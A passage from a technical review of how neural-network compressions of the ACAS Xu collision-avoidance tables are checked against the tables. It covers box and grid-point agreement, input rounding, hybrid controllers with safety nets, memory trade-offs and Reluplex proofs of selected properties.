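| 1 | turn | −0.2 | turn |
| 2 | COC | 0.8 | COC |
| 3 | COC | 1.8 | COC |

The agreement rate is 100%. Beyond $r = 2$, however, $d$ falls with a slope of −3, crosses zero at about 2.27 and reaches −0.7 at 2.5. It then rises with a slope of 5 and crosses zero again at 2.64. Between these crossings the network outputs a turn, although the table gives COC at the grid points on both sides. This is typical of overfitting. It is harmless at the grid points, but an aircraft can also be between them, where the network's output may be wrong.

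To catch such errors, Damour and colleagues divide the input space into boxes, the continuous regions bounded by neighbouring grid points. In the example, a box is just an interval between two grid points; with five continuous inputs, it has 32 corners. The network passes the check for a box $B$ if

$$\text{advisories}_{\text{network}}(B) \subseteq \text{advisories}_{\text{table}}(B).$$

The left side contains every advisory the network gives anywhere in the box, and the right side contains the table's advisories at the corners.

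| Box | Network's advisories | Table's advisories at the corners | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | turn | turn | pass |
| 1 to 2 | turn, COC | turn, COC | pass |
| 2 to 3 | turn, COC | COC | fail |

The box check requires software that can bound the network's outputs over a whole region, because running the network only at the corners can miss a dip between them. The dip in the example is easy to find because a piecewise linear function takes its lowest value on an interval at an end or a kink, and there is a kink at 2.5. A network with five inputs and 300 hidden units has far too many linear pieces to inspect by hand.

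The box check allows some differences from the table. In the box from 1 to 2, the network switches from turning to COC at 1.2. A system that looks up the nearest grid point would switch at 1.5, so between 1.2 and 1.5 the network omits a turn that the lookup would give. For an aircraft, that could be worse than the needless turn between 2.27 and 2.64, which the check catches. One defense of the tolerance is that the table has no entries between 1 and 2, so the switch at 1.5 results only from the grid spacing.

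The freedom this gives the network depends on how many boxes have mixed corners. Damour and colleagues examined 304,000 boxes with both speeds fixed and $\tau = 0$, and the table allowed only one advisory in 87% of them. The advisory changes between corners in the remaining 13%, which therefore include the boxes that determine when a turn starts and in which direction.

Box agreement does not imply grid-point agreement. If a table has "turn", "COC" and "turn" at three consecutive grid points, a network that always turns passes both box checks, since each box has a corner with "turn", but it is wrong at the middle point. The box and grid-point checks can each find errors that the other misses, so a developer who wants to rely on a network between grid points needs both.

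### Why the scores may have to agree too

Score agreement means that the network reproduces the table's scores as well as its advisories. An approximation will rarely reproduce them exactly, so a practical requirement would set a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$|\hat Q(s,a) - Q(s,a)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every grid point } s \text{ and advisory } a.$$

If every network score is within $\varepsilon$ of the table's score, the network gives the same advisory as the table wherever the table's best score leads the second-best by more than $2\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the network underestimates the best score by $\varepsilon$ and overestimates the second-best by $\varepsilon$, which reduces the lead by $2\varepsilon$.

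The scores matter when the sensors leave several states possible. Suppose that in the example, the table's score differences between COC and turning are −9, −6, 1 and 2 at the four grid points. The signs match those of $d$, so the advisories are the same. Now let the sensors indicate that the intruder is equally likely to be at distance 1 or 2. The weighted differences are

$$\text{table: } 0.5(-6) + 0.5(1) = -2.5, \qquad \text{network: } 0.5(-0.2) + 0.5(0.8) = 0.3.$$

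The table's scores lead to a turn and the network's lead to COC, even though the two agree on the advisory at every grid point. At distance 1, COC scores much worse than turning in the table but only slightly worse in the network. The same disagreement can occur with two intruders, one at each distance, if the system adds their scores, with a total of −5 for the table and 0.6 for the network.

Score agreement limits such errors. The weights of the possible states add up to one, so a weighted total is off by at most $\varepsilon$. But when the system adds the scores for $n$ intruders, the errors can add up to $n\varepsilon$, and the best advisory is certain to stay the same only if it leads by more than $2n\varepsilon$. With 30 intruders, the most the system may have to track, a tolerance of 0.1 would require a lead of more than 6 points.

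Much of the work on full agreement tries to match only the table's advisories, not its scores. Christensen and colleagues trained their final networks to identify only the best advisory. They argue that discarding the scores does not change the system's behaviour at the grid points, which is true for one intruder in a known state. Boniol and colleagues also keep only the advisories in their exact compression of the table, and they acknowledge that it therefore can't handle several intruders.

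### Nearest neighbour or interpolation

What counts as agreement between grid points depends on how the original system computes scores there. Christensen and colleagues write that the original implementations interpolate, blending the scores of the surrounding grid points. They cite the two papers by Julian and colleagues on compressing the table, but both papers describe a lookup at the nearest grid point. In the 2016 paper, Julian and colleagues write that nearest-neighbour interpolation "can be used" for states off the grid, and they attribute the choppy look of the table's policy plots partly to this method. In the 2018 paper, they state outright that the system uses nearest-neighbour interpolation, and later write that the network interpolates better than the original table.

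For the standardized tables, Boniol and colleagues also describe a lookup at the nearest grid point and cite the European standard, ED-275. Both the prototype and the standard therefore probably use nearest-neighbour lookup, although the evidence for the standard is one paper's description. The confusion may come from the term "nearest-neighbour interpolation", which sounds like blending but means copying the closest entry.

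In the example, the table's score difference rises from −6 at $r = 1$ to 1 at $r = 2$, so linear interpolation puts the zero crossing at $1 + 6/7 \approx 1.86$. An interpolating system would turn for $r$ up to 1.86, a nearest-neighbour system up to 1.5 and the network only up to 1.2.

Interpolation would also undermine the box check. Take two neighbouring grid points with these invented scores:

| | COC | Weak left | Strong left |
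|---|---|---|---|
| One corner | −2 | −3 | −8 |
| Halfway (interpolated) | −5 | −3 | −5 |
| Other corner | −8 | −3 | −2 |

Halfway between the corners, weak left has the best score, although it isn't the best advisory at either corner. A network that gave weak left there would match the interpolating system but fail a check that only allows the advisories at the corners. This can't happen with nearest-neighbour lookup, because the grid point nearest to any input in a box is one of the box's corners. Inside the box, the table-based system can therefore give exactly the advisories found at the corners.

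Nearest-neighbour lookup also extends the table's advisories to every real-valued input within the grid's limits, so the table is a complete specification for those inputs too. Under a strict reading, the network in the example violates this specification between 1.2 and 1.5. It is debatable whether developers should enforce it this strictly. Julian and colleagues believe that the network sometimes avoids collisions because it doesn't copy the table's jumps between grid points.

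### Rounding the inputs to make a complete check possible

Jia and Rinard propose a simple way to enforce the strict reading. They put a rounding step $q$ in front of the network $f$, so that the deployed system computes

$$f^q(x) = f(q(x)),$$

where $q(x)$ is the grid point nearest to $x$. They call this input quantization. Each input is rounded separately. In their table, for instance, the 41 values for each angle are 9 degrees apart, so the system treats a bearing of 20 degrees as 18 degrees. The network only ever receives grid points, and there are finitely many of them. Running it once on each one is therefore a complete proof (or refutation) of any open-loop property of the rounded system, and full agreement with the table is one such property.

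Rounding removes both discrepancies in the worked example. A distance of 2.4 becomes 2, where the network correctly gives COC, and a distance of 1.3 becomes 1, where it correctly gives a turn. The dip between 2.27 and 2.64 is still part of the function $d$, but no rounded input falls there. In general, if a network agrees with the table at every grid point and its inputs are rounded to the nearest grid point, it gives the same advisory as nearest-neighbour lookup for every measured state.

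Christensen and colleagues use the same kind of rounding and describe it as a deliberate deviation from the original system. But the original system also uses the nearest grid point, so their guarantee is stronger than they claim and extends to inputs between the grid points. For a rounded system, the simple grid check is even stricter than the box check, which would accept a switch anywhere between 1 and 2.

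Rounding inputs to the table's grid means the network can no longer smooth the transitions between grid points. It can also distort an encounter considerably. With an angle step of 9 degrees, the bearing can be off by up to 4.5 degrees, which at a distance of 10,000 feet shifts the intruder sideways by about 785 feet, more than the 500 feet that define an NMAC. Jia and Rinard consider the loss acceptable because Julian and colleagues' simulations of the original table also used nearest-neighbour lookup. They also suggest rounding to a finer grid than the table's, which would let the network interpolate. However, the table has no computed scores for the additional points, so developers could check selected properties there but could not compare the network's answers with independent ones.

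Enumeration has advantages over tools that analyse a network's internal calculations. Many of these tools treat the weights and sums as exact real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of every operation. Jia and Rinard note that this difference has occasionally led Reluplex, an early verification tool, to report violations that did not exist. Enumeration avoids the problem by running the actual program. Bak and Tran point out that it also works for any type of network, because it needs only the outputs. However, the result strictly holds only for the implementation that was run. Where two advisories have nearly equal scores, another processor or software library might round differently and reverse their order.

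Jia and Rinard compared their method with ReluVal, a tool that calculates bounds on a network's outputs over a continuous region. For the strong-left property, ReluVal took 0.622 seconds with a small network and 171 seconds with a larger one. Running either network on the property's 60 grid points took 0.002 seconds. Running them on all 860,672 grid points took 0.384 seconds for the small network and 0.866 seconds for the larger one. Enumeration is faster largely because the system was changed. ReluVal has to cover every input in the region for the original network, while enumeration checks 60 inputs to a network whose inputs are rounded to the grid.

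### The cost of checking every grid point

For the prototype table, a rough estimate starts from the 0.6 milliseconds that one evaluation of the large network took on a modern computer:

$$120{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0006\ \text{s} = 72{,}000\ \text{s} = 20\ \text{hours}.$$

This is already practical for a check that has to be done once per version of the network. The 45 small networks are about 50 times faster, so checking them takes less than half an hour. Jia and Rinard's small network is similar in size, and they needed about 0.45 microseconds per state when they evaluated many states together on one processor core. At that speed, 120 million states would take less than a minute.

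Checking the program on the hardware that will fly takes longer. Boniol and colleagues measured an average of 514 microseconds per network evaluation on the BeagleBone Green, a small embedded computer. At that rate, checking the roughly 450 million states of the five standardized tables would take about 64 hours on one board, and several identical boards could share the work.

The number of inputs is the main limit, because each new input multiplies the number of states by the number of values that input can take. The estimates below use Jia and Rinard's grid and their time of 0.45 microseconds per state. They are optimistic because they leave out any growth the network might need as inputs are added.

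| Inputs | States | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and two angles | 53,792 | 0.02 s |
| + ownship speed (4 values) | 215,168 | 0.1 s |
| + intruder speed (4 values) | 860,672 | 0.4 s |
| + $\tau$ (7 values) | 6.0 million | 2.7 s |
| + previous advisory (5 values) | 30.1 million | 13 s |
| + distance, two angles, speed and $\tau$ of a second intruder | 45 trillion | 230 days |

Checking a single network for two intruders would thus take months instead of seconds, and a third intruder would multiply the time by another 1.5 million. ACAS Xu avoids this by evaluating each intruder separately and combining the scores, which is another reason to preserve the scores. A finer grid also takes longer to check, because halving the spacing of the distance, both angles and both speeds multiplies the number of states by about 32.

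The ACAS Xu table is small enough that full agreement is easy to check, and the networks fail the check. Julian and colleagues' first network, with its policy error of 2.02%, violates the requirement at about 2.4 million grid points. Jia and Rinard's networks matched their table in 96.87% and 98.54% of states, which leaves about 27,000 and 12,600 wrong advisories. But the same check also identifies every state where a network is wrong, and the table has the right advisory for each of them.

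## Storing the network's errors beside it

A developer who knows every state where the network is wrong can store the table's advisories for those states on the aircraft and use the network for all the others. Damour and colleagues proposed this design for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* and called it a hybrid controller. It consists of the neural networks, a safety net and a check module. The safety net is an extract of the table, and the check module is conventional code that selects whether the network or the safety net supplies the advisory.

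Before the flight, the developers train the networks, compare them with the table over the whole input space, and copy the table's entries into the safety net wherever the two disagree. In flight, the check module looks for the current encounter in the safety net. The system uses the table's entry if it is there and runs the network otherwise.

The check module uses only the input, so it doesn't need to test whether the network's output is plausible. Most learned systems can't be checked this way. ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023), a presentation from an artificial intelligence institute in Toulouse, describes monitors for networks that process camera images. These monitors must estimate from the image or the network's internal activity whether the network is about to fail, because nobody has a list of its errors.

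The contents of the safety net depend on the kind of agreement the developers want. The small example network from the previous section gave COC at the grid points 2 and 3 but a turn between 2.27 and 2.64. If the developers require agreement in every box, the safety net must include the whole box from 2 to 3, and the system gives COC everywhere in it. If they only require agreement at the grid points and round all inputs to the grid, the safety net for this network is empty.

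A more accurate network needs a smaller safety net but does not make the system more correct. A program that always answers COC would be just as correct if the safety net contained every state in which the table prescribes a turn. Christensen and colleagues likewise say that their worst network would satisfy the requirement as well as their best, but would need a larger safety net.

### The premises of the argument

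The claim that a hybrid controller is correct for every permitted input rests on four premises:

1. The table's advisory is the acceptable output for every permitted input.
2. The comparison before the flight finds every permitted input for which the network's advisory is unacceptable.
3. In flight, the check module recognizes all these inputs, and the safety net returns the table's advisory for them.
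4. The network on the aircraft gives the same advisories as the network in the comparison.

The conclusion follows if all four are true. The comparison may flag some inputs unnecessarily, which uses extra memory but is otherwise harmless. If it misses an input, the guarantee fails for that input.

Damour and colleagues support the claim that the table's advisory is acceptable by pointing out that the tables are part of the standard and that the authorities have accepted them. Whether the table is safe is a separate question. Even if it is, the premise only covers a single intruder in a known state. When several states or intruders are possible, the system combines scores, but the comparison only covers the best advisory. The networks of Damour and colleagues predict scores, so their controller could add them up. With two intruders, however, it might take one set of scores from the network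 and the other from the safety net. The argument doesn't guarantee that their sum leads to the same advisory as the sum of two sets from the table.

If the in-flight lookup misses a stored input, the system silently uses the network's answer, which the developers already know is wrong. When the stored inputs are boxes, a state on the face between two boxes belongs to both, so the check module must use the safety net if either box is stored there. When they are grid points, comparing numbers can miss a match because of rounding. The angles in HorizontalCAS are multiples of π/20, which a computer can only store approximately, and two programs may round them differently. Identifying each grid point by its integer position in the grid avoids this problem.

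The network on the aircraft may also differ slightly from the one in the comparison. ANITI describes a tool, ACETONE, that translates trained networks into C code suitable for avionics. The translated network's outputs match the original's to within about one millionth. If the scores of two advisories are closer than that, the translated network may choose the other one. Developers who compare the systems point by point can repeat the comparison on the aircraft's processor. For proofs over boxes, they could require the winning score to lead by more than the possible rounding error.

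Whether the comparison finds every disagreement depends on the method. At the grid points, running the network on each one is enough. At the speeds Christensen and colleagues measured on a desktop processor (20 microseconds per evaluation for HorizontalCAS and 46 for VerticalCAS), this would take less than a minute for HorizontalCAS and about half an hour for VerticalCAS. Comparison over boxes is the hard part of the design because each box contains infinitely many inputs.

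### Searching the boxes for disagreements

Damour and colleagues examined the five networks for $\tau = 0$, one for each previous advisory, and fixed the ownship's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414. The remaining inputs are the distance and the two angles, so the boxes are three-dimensional. The total of 304,000 boxes equals 5 × 38 × 40 × 40, as expected from five tables with 39 distances and 41 values for each angle. This supports the suspicion that Boniol and colleagues swapped the two counts in their description of the standardized tables.

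For the box check, the researchers started with DeepPoly, a fast tool that computes an over-approximation, which is a set containing every output the network can produce in the box and possibly some that it can't. The box passes if this set contains only advisories that the table has at the corners. Otherwise, the result is "unknown", because the network may never produce the extra advisories.

A single unit is enough to show how this happens. Suppose that the difference between the scores of COC and a turn is

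$$d(x) = 0.1 - 0.5x + \max(0, x), \qquad -0.5 \le x \le 0.5.$$

The lowest value is 0.1, at $x = 0$, so the network gives COC everywhere in this interval. DeepPoly encloses the bent function $\max(0, x)$ between straight lines. The lower line can be 0 or $x$. The lower bound on the difference is then either $0.1 - 0.5x$, which falls to −0.15 at the right end, or $0.1 + 0.5x$, which falls to −0.15 at the left end. Because both bounds go below zero, DeepPoly can't rule out a turn. An exact solver can treat negative and positive $x$ separately. The function is linear in each half, so the solver finds the true minimum of 0.1. A network with 300 hidden units may have many units that bend within the same box, and the number of combinations to check can become enormous.

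The researchers passed the undecided boxes to two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet. They ran the procedure on three sets of networks: the older networks used in most of the literature, a newly trained set of the same shape (regular50, with six hidden layers of 50 units), and a new set whose layers shrink from 128 to 16 units (decreasing128). DeepPoly took 14 to 16 minutes per set. The exact solvers took 63 hours for the older networks and 48 and 56 hours for the two new sets. Any box still without a proof went into the safety net, so a failure of the tools could only make the safety net larger than necessary.

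DeepPoly dealt quickly with regions where the table's scores are far apart. The boxes left for the exact solvers were mostly those where the system orders a manoeuvre. About 95% of the table's advisories are COC at distances above 10,000 feet, but below 5,000 feet only 15% are, while 38% are strong left and 36% strong right. In training, the networks' agreement with the table also dropped as the distance decreased, and at very short range the scores were so close that they were hard for the networks to rank. The safety net will therefore probably be used more often in a dangerous encounter than its share of the input space suggests.

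### Beyond fixed speeds

The proofs cover only one pair of speeds. Damour and colleagues justify this by saying that these speeds are usually the worst case and that decisions are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. But full agreement requires identical decisions in every case. The proofs also leave out faster aircraft, although the standard covers speeds up to 600 knots (about 1,013 feet per second), according to Christensen and colleagues. The second premise is therefore unproven for the ACAS Xu tables as a whole.

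In later work, ANITI, some of whose researchers co-wrote the 2021 paper, reports results for the original boxes and for about 36.8 million five-dimensional boxes, in which both speeds also vary. There are 121 times as many five-dimensional boxes as original ones, as expected, because 12 values for each speed give 11 intervals per speed, and 11 × 11 = 121.

| Networks | Time, fixed speeds | Boxes proven | Time, varying speeds | Boxes proven |
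|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reluplex NN" | 5 days | 84% | over a year | – |
| "adversarial" | 17 hours | 94% | 29 days | 93.4% |
| "Corner" | 32 hours | 90% | over a month | – |
| "deellip" | 26 minutes | 92% | 3 days | 92.9% |

The labels probably refer to how the networks were trained. Adversarial training adds inputs chosen to mislead the network, and deel-lip is a software library for networks whose outputs can't change faster than a set rate. A slowly changing function is easier to bound over a box, which would explain why the "deellip" networks needed minutes instead of days. They left slightly more boxes unproven than the "adversarial" networks did when speeds varied, so using them would take some extra memory but make the proof much faster.

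The share of unproven boxes hardly changed when the speeds varied. It rose from 5.9% to 6.6% for the "adversarial" networks and fell from 7.9% to 7.1% for the "deellip" networks. The slice with fixed speeds therefore gave a fair estimate of the safety net's size. The full search is still necessary because the safety net has to list the boxes that fail at each speed.

### What a failed box costs

Damour and colleagues describe each failed box by two opposite corners. In three dimensions, that takes six numbers, or 24 bytes at four bytes per number. With this encoding, they report safety nets of 974 kB for the older networks, 4.1 kB for regular50 and 4.0 kB for decreasing128. Dividing by 24 gives about 40,600 failed boxes for the older networks, or 13% of the total, and about 170 for each of the new sets. Christensen and colleagues cite the same paper but give much larger safety nets for the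 new sets, 162 kB and 39 kB, which would correspond to about 6,750 and 1,625 boxes. It is unclear why the figures differ, but in both cases the new networks need a far smaller safety net than the old ones.

The 24 bytes give the check module the box's location but no advisory. To return the table's advisory, the safety net also needs the advisories at the box's eight corners, which at three bits each would add 3 bytes per box. Supplying the scores as well would take 80 bytes for the corners, though neighbouring boxes could share some of those bytes.

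With varying speeds, a box has five dimensions and its two corners take up 40 bytes. The "adversarial" networks left about 2.4 million boxes unproven, so a list of them would take

$$2{,}431{,}000 \times 40 \text{ bytes} \approx 97 \text{ MB}.$$

That figure is for $\tau = 0$ alone. The standardized tables have about 47 million states at $\tau = 0$, and storing the best advisory for each in a single byte would take 47 MB, half as much as the list of the network's errors would.

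A better format would save most of this memory. The check module only has to look up whether a box is in the safety net, which takes one bit per box, or 4.6 MB for all 36.8 million. But the comparison with a plain list of advisories applies to any hybrid controller that discards the scores, and it matters even more for the DLR study below.

### Conflicting figures for the networks' size

Published figures for the memory the networks need differ by a factor of almost 100. Most studies use networks with 13,305 parameters each. At four bytes per parameter, 45 of them take up 2.4 MB.

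| Source | What the figure covers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) | 45 networks | about 3 MB |
| Damour and colleagues (2021) | 45 existing networks | 150 MB |
| Same paper, as quoted by Christensen and colleagues | Newly trained networks, constant width | 122 MB |
| Same paper, as quoted by Christensen and colleagues | Newly trained networks, decreasing width | 218 MB |
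| ANITI (2023) | 45 networks | 3 MB |
| Boniol and colleagues (2026) | One network | 53 kB |
| Boniol and colleagues, citing a doctoral thesis | Networks and safety net, one table input fixed | about 65 MB |

The 65 MB figure is the easiest to reconcile with the others because it includes the safety net. At 40 bytes per box, about 1.6 million failed boxes would take up 65 MB. That is 4.3% of the five-dimensional boxes at one value of $\tau$, slightly less than the share ANITI reports.

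The figures from 122 to 218 MB are for the networks alone and are harder to explain. Christensen and colleagues attribute them partly to large networks. But regular50 has fewer parameters per network than their HorizontalCAS networks, which have 21,105 each, and 40 of those take up only 3.22 MiB (a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes). Storing each parameter in eight bytes would double the 2.4 MB, and including the extra values that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter would triple it. Reaching 122 MB at four bytes per parameter would take about 2,300 networks the size of those in regular50.

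A simple unit error doesn't explain the figures either. The decreasing128 network has 11,717 parameters, 12% fewer than regular50, yet the networks of decreasing width supposedly need 79% more memory. If the figure refers to decreasing256, a larger variant also tested in the paper, the networks should need 3.4 times as much memory as regular50. According to the 2021 paper, the failed boxes take up about a tenth of the networks' memory. The safety net is 162 kB, which roughly fits that ratio if the networks take up 2.4 MB, but not if they take up 122 MB.

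The large figures therefore remain unexplained. The parameter count and three of the other sources give 2.4 to 3 MB, so a designer should use that range for the 45 standard networks.

### Hybrids for the two open systems

In 2026, Christensen and colleagues published safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues, 2024) had presented the group's preliminary work. Unlike Damour and colleagues, Christensen and colleagues released the networks, the safety nets and the code, so others can check the result.

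Their design uses 40 networks for HorizontalCAS, one for each combination of eight values of $\tau$ and five previous advisories. It uses nine for VerticalCAS, one for each previous advisory. After training, they ran each network on all its grid points and stored the points it got wrong, with the table's advisory for each. In flight, the system rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point before it consults the safety net.

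To keep the hybrids small, the researchers varied the networks' layers (2 to 7), units per layer (25 to 200), activation function, and training target, and trained each combination five times. Networks with three to five layers left the fewest errors. Beyond 50 to 100 units per layer, results varied more between runs but did not improve. ReLU did better than two newer activation functions, which the researchers attribute to the sharp boundaries between advisories, since these suit a function with a kink.

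Networks trained only to name the best advisory typically left at most a tenth as many errors as networks trained to reproduce all the scores, particularly when the networks were small. Damour and colleagues had found the opposite, but Christensen and colleagues point out that the earlier study trained only one network shape to name the advisory, a wide one designed for predicting scores. Both results can therefore be right. However, only the networks that predict scores could handle several intruders.

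| System | Hidden layers | Networks | Safety net | Total | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | 3 of 100 units | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB | 99.65% |
| VerticalCAS | 5 of 100 units | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB | 97.77% |

Coverage is the share of grid points that the network gets right. The HorizontalCAS network gets 0.35% of points wrong, or about 7,500, and the VerticalCAS network gets 2.23% wrong, or about 814,000. The hybrids correct all of these errors, so they agree with the tables at every grid point.

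The coverage of VerticalCAS is surprisingly low. In the tests of different network shapes, the median error rate for VerticalCAS was ten to a hundred times lower than for HorizontalCAS. In the final system, its average error rate is six times higher than that of HorizontalCAS, even though the researchers kept the best of five training runs for each network. A few bad networks could explain the reversal, because they would raise an average much more than a median. If one of the nine networks got 20% of its points wrong and the other eight were almost perfect, the average would be about 2.2%. Retraining that network, or dividing its task, would then remove most of the safety net. The researchers note that the nine networks differ considerably in difficulty, and they expect the largest savings from choosing the shape of each one separately.

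The paper limits its guarantee to the grid points and leaves proofs for continuous regions to later work. But because the system rounds its inputs, the guarantee also covers the states between them, provided that the reference is a nearest-neighbour lookup.

### Comparing the hybrids with a plain table

Christensen and colleagues describe their HorizontalCAS hybrid as almost three orders of magnitude smaller than the original and their VerticalCAS hybrid as slightly more than one order smaller. The hybrids take up 4.76 MiB and 222.83 MiB, which makes them about 860 and 18 times smaller than the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X implementation needs. But neither hybrid contains the full system. HorizontalCAS has about 2.2 million grid points and VerticalCAS about 36 million, while the five standardized tables for ACAS Xu have about 470 million.

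It is fairer to compare the hybrids with the tables they replace. With every score stored in four bytes, these tables would take up 41 MiB and about 1,250 MiB, so the hybrids are 8.6 and 5.6 times smaller. Even this comparison favors the hybrids, because the tables contain the scores and the hybrids don't. A developer who is willing to discard the scores can store the best advisory for every grid point in a plain array. The paper doesn't consider the sizes of these arrays, but they follow directly from the grids.

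| Representation of the advisories | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid as published | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Array, one byte per grid point | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |
| Array, three or four bits per grid point | 0.77 MiB | 17.4 MiB |

Both arrays store the right advisory for every grid point, need no network and are smaller than the hybrids. For HorizontalCAS, the networks alone are larger than an array with one byte per grid point.

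The comparison can be put more generally. Let $n$ be the number of grid points, $e$ the share that the networks get wrong, $b$ the bytes per entry in the safety net, $c$ the bytes per grid point in the array and $S$ the size of the networks. The hybrid is smaller than the array only if

$$S + e\,n\,b < n\,c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad e < \frac{c - S/n}{b}.$$

The HorizontalCAS networks use 1.57 bytes per grid point ($S/n$), so they would take more space than an array with one byte per grid point even if they made no errors. The VerticalCAS networks use only 0.04 bytes per grid point, but each entry in their safety net takes about 280 bytes. For the networks and safety net together to take less space than the array, the networks could get at most 0.34% of the grid points wrong, and they get 2.23% wrong.

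The entries are so large because the safety net uses a k-d tree, a search structure, from a general-purpose software library. A binary format would need only 17 bytes per entry for VerticalCAS, and the paper estimates that this would reduce the hybrid to about 20 MiB. That is smaller than the array with one byte per grid point but slightly larger than the one with four bits per point. The paper's figures (17 bytes for each of 814,000 entries, plus the networks) add up to a little under 15 MiB, so the estimate may include some overhead.

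The paper also suggests replacing the coordinates with positions in the grid. Four bytes are enough for the position and the advisory, which would reduce the VerticalCAS hybrid to about 4.5 MiB, roughly a quarter of the size of the smallest array. This would barely help HorizontalCAS, since its networks alone take up 3.22 MiB.

Christensen and colleagues warn against treating any of their sizes as an estimate for the standardized systems. HorizontalCAS fixes the speeds and stops at 56,000 feet, while the standard requires surveillance out to about 85,000 feet. VerticalCAS covers vertical rates only up to 6,000 feet per minute instead of 10,000. A larger input space would produce more errors to store, and a more complicated policy would probably need larger networks.

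The five standardized ACAS Xu tables have fixed grids, however, so a rough estimate is possible. An array with three bits for each of their 472 million states would take up 177 MB, more than the 120 MB that Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen considered small enough for existing avionics. If 45 small networks agreed with the tables in 95.4% of states, the lower of the two rates that Christensen and colleagues quote from the 2021 paper, about 21.7 million states would go into the safety net. At four bytes each, these would take up 87 MB. The networks would add 2.4 MB, bringing the hybrid to about 89 MB, which is within the limit. The margin is narrow, since the hybrid would exceed the limit if agreement fell below about 93.8%, and would be larger than the array if it fell below about 91%.

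## Proving selected properties of the networks

Most researchers who apply formal verification to the ACAS Xu networks prove open-loop properties rather than trying to prove full agreement with the table. An open-loop property concerns a single evaluation of the network and requires the output to satisfy a certain condition for every input in a certain region. One example is that the network never gives "clear of conflict" (COC) when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. Running the network on examples can't prove this for the whole region.

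Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, published the first proofs of this kind for the 45 small networks. Two of the networks' developers, Julian and Kochenderfer, were among the authors. (Guy Katz, the lead author, is not the Katz who led the 2025 survey of collision avoidance.)

### From a property to a query

To prove a property, the researchers ask a solver to find an input that violates it. In the example above, the region is

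$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800, \quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06, \quad \psi \ge 3.10, \quad v_{own} \ge 980, \quad v_{int} \ge 960,$$

with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. The query combines three groups of constraints:

- the input ranges above
- the network's equations, which fix every unit's value given the values in the previous layer
- the negated conclusion, which here is that COC wins

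These networks give each advisory a score, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The negated conclusion is therefore $y_{COC} \le y_a$ for each of the other four advisories $a$.

If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, the property is false, and the solution includes an encounter in which the network gives COC. Anyone can confirm this by running the network on that encounter. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the query is unsatisfiable, which proves the property for every input in the region, including those between grid points.

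Some properties take more than one query to prove. For example, to prove that strong right scores lowest, the solver must show that none of the other four advisories can have an equal or lower score, which takes one query for each.

Katz and his co-authors also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof translates a notoriously hard type of logic puzzle into ReLU networks. For instance, if $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are each 0 or 1, the expression $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$ is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network built from pieces like this can represent any puzzle of that type, so a fast solver for networks would also solve the puzzles quickly.

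### Why each unit splits the problem in two

The difficulty comes from the bend in each ReLU unit. The paper illustrates it with a network that has one input $x$ and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

These equations compute the absolute value of $x$. (The paper describes the output as always identical to the input, but with these equations that is only true when $x$ isn't negative.) A unit is active if it passes its sum on and inactive if it outputs zero, so there are four combinations:

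| First unit | Second unit | Possible inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | $x \ge 0$ | $x$ |
| inactive | active | $x \le 0$ | $-x$ |
| active | active | $x = 0$ | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | $x = 0$ | 0 |

Within each combination, all the equations are linear, so the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can decide whether a solution exists. But every additional unit doubles the number of combinations. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so it has $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

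Reluplex, whose name combines "ReLU" and "simplex", avoids most of these splits by postponing them. The simplex method starts with trial values that may break some constraints and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex handles the bends the same way. It stores two values for each unit, $b$ before the activation function and $f$ after it, and lets them temporarily violate $f = \max(0, b)$.

Suppose the query is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. All values start at zero.

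1. The output $y$ is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. Since $y = f_1 + f_2$, it also raises $f_1$ to 0.5. All linear constraints now hold, but $f_1 = 0.5$ while $\max(0, b_1) = 0$.
3. To repair the first unit, it raises $b_1$ to 0.5.
4. Since $b_1 = x$, it sets $x$ to 0.5, and since $b_2 = -x$, it sets $b_2$ to −0.5. The second unit's output is still zero, as it should be.

Every constraint now holds. The solver has found the solution $x = 0.5$ without considering any of the four combinations separately.

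Now suppose the query is whether an input between −1 and 1 can produce an output of at least 1.5. The linear constraints alone permit this, for example with $x = 0$ and $f_1 = f_2 = 0.75$, but each repair of a unit violates another constraint. After repairing the same unit five times, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases. If $x \ge 0$, the second unit is inactive, so $y = x \le 1$. If $x \le 0$, the first unit is inactive, so $y = -x \le 1$. The output is below 1.5 in both cases, so the query is unsatisfiable. One split was enough because determining whether the first unit was active also determined this for the second.

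The same effect makes the ACAS Xu networks manageable. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, the bounds determined whether each remaining unit was active. For comparison, they gave eight easy queries on two of the networks to five general-purpose solvers, with a limit of four hours each. Two solvers solved none, two solved two each, and the best solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

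### The ten properties and the results

The researchers checked ten properties, of which the first four each concern many networks and the other six each concern one. The reported times exclude queries that timed out.

| | Property | Networks | Proved | Violated | Timed out | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship, the cost of COC stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 109.6 |
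| 2 | In the same situation, COC is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23.0 |
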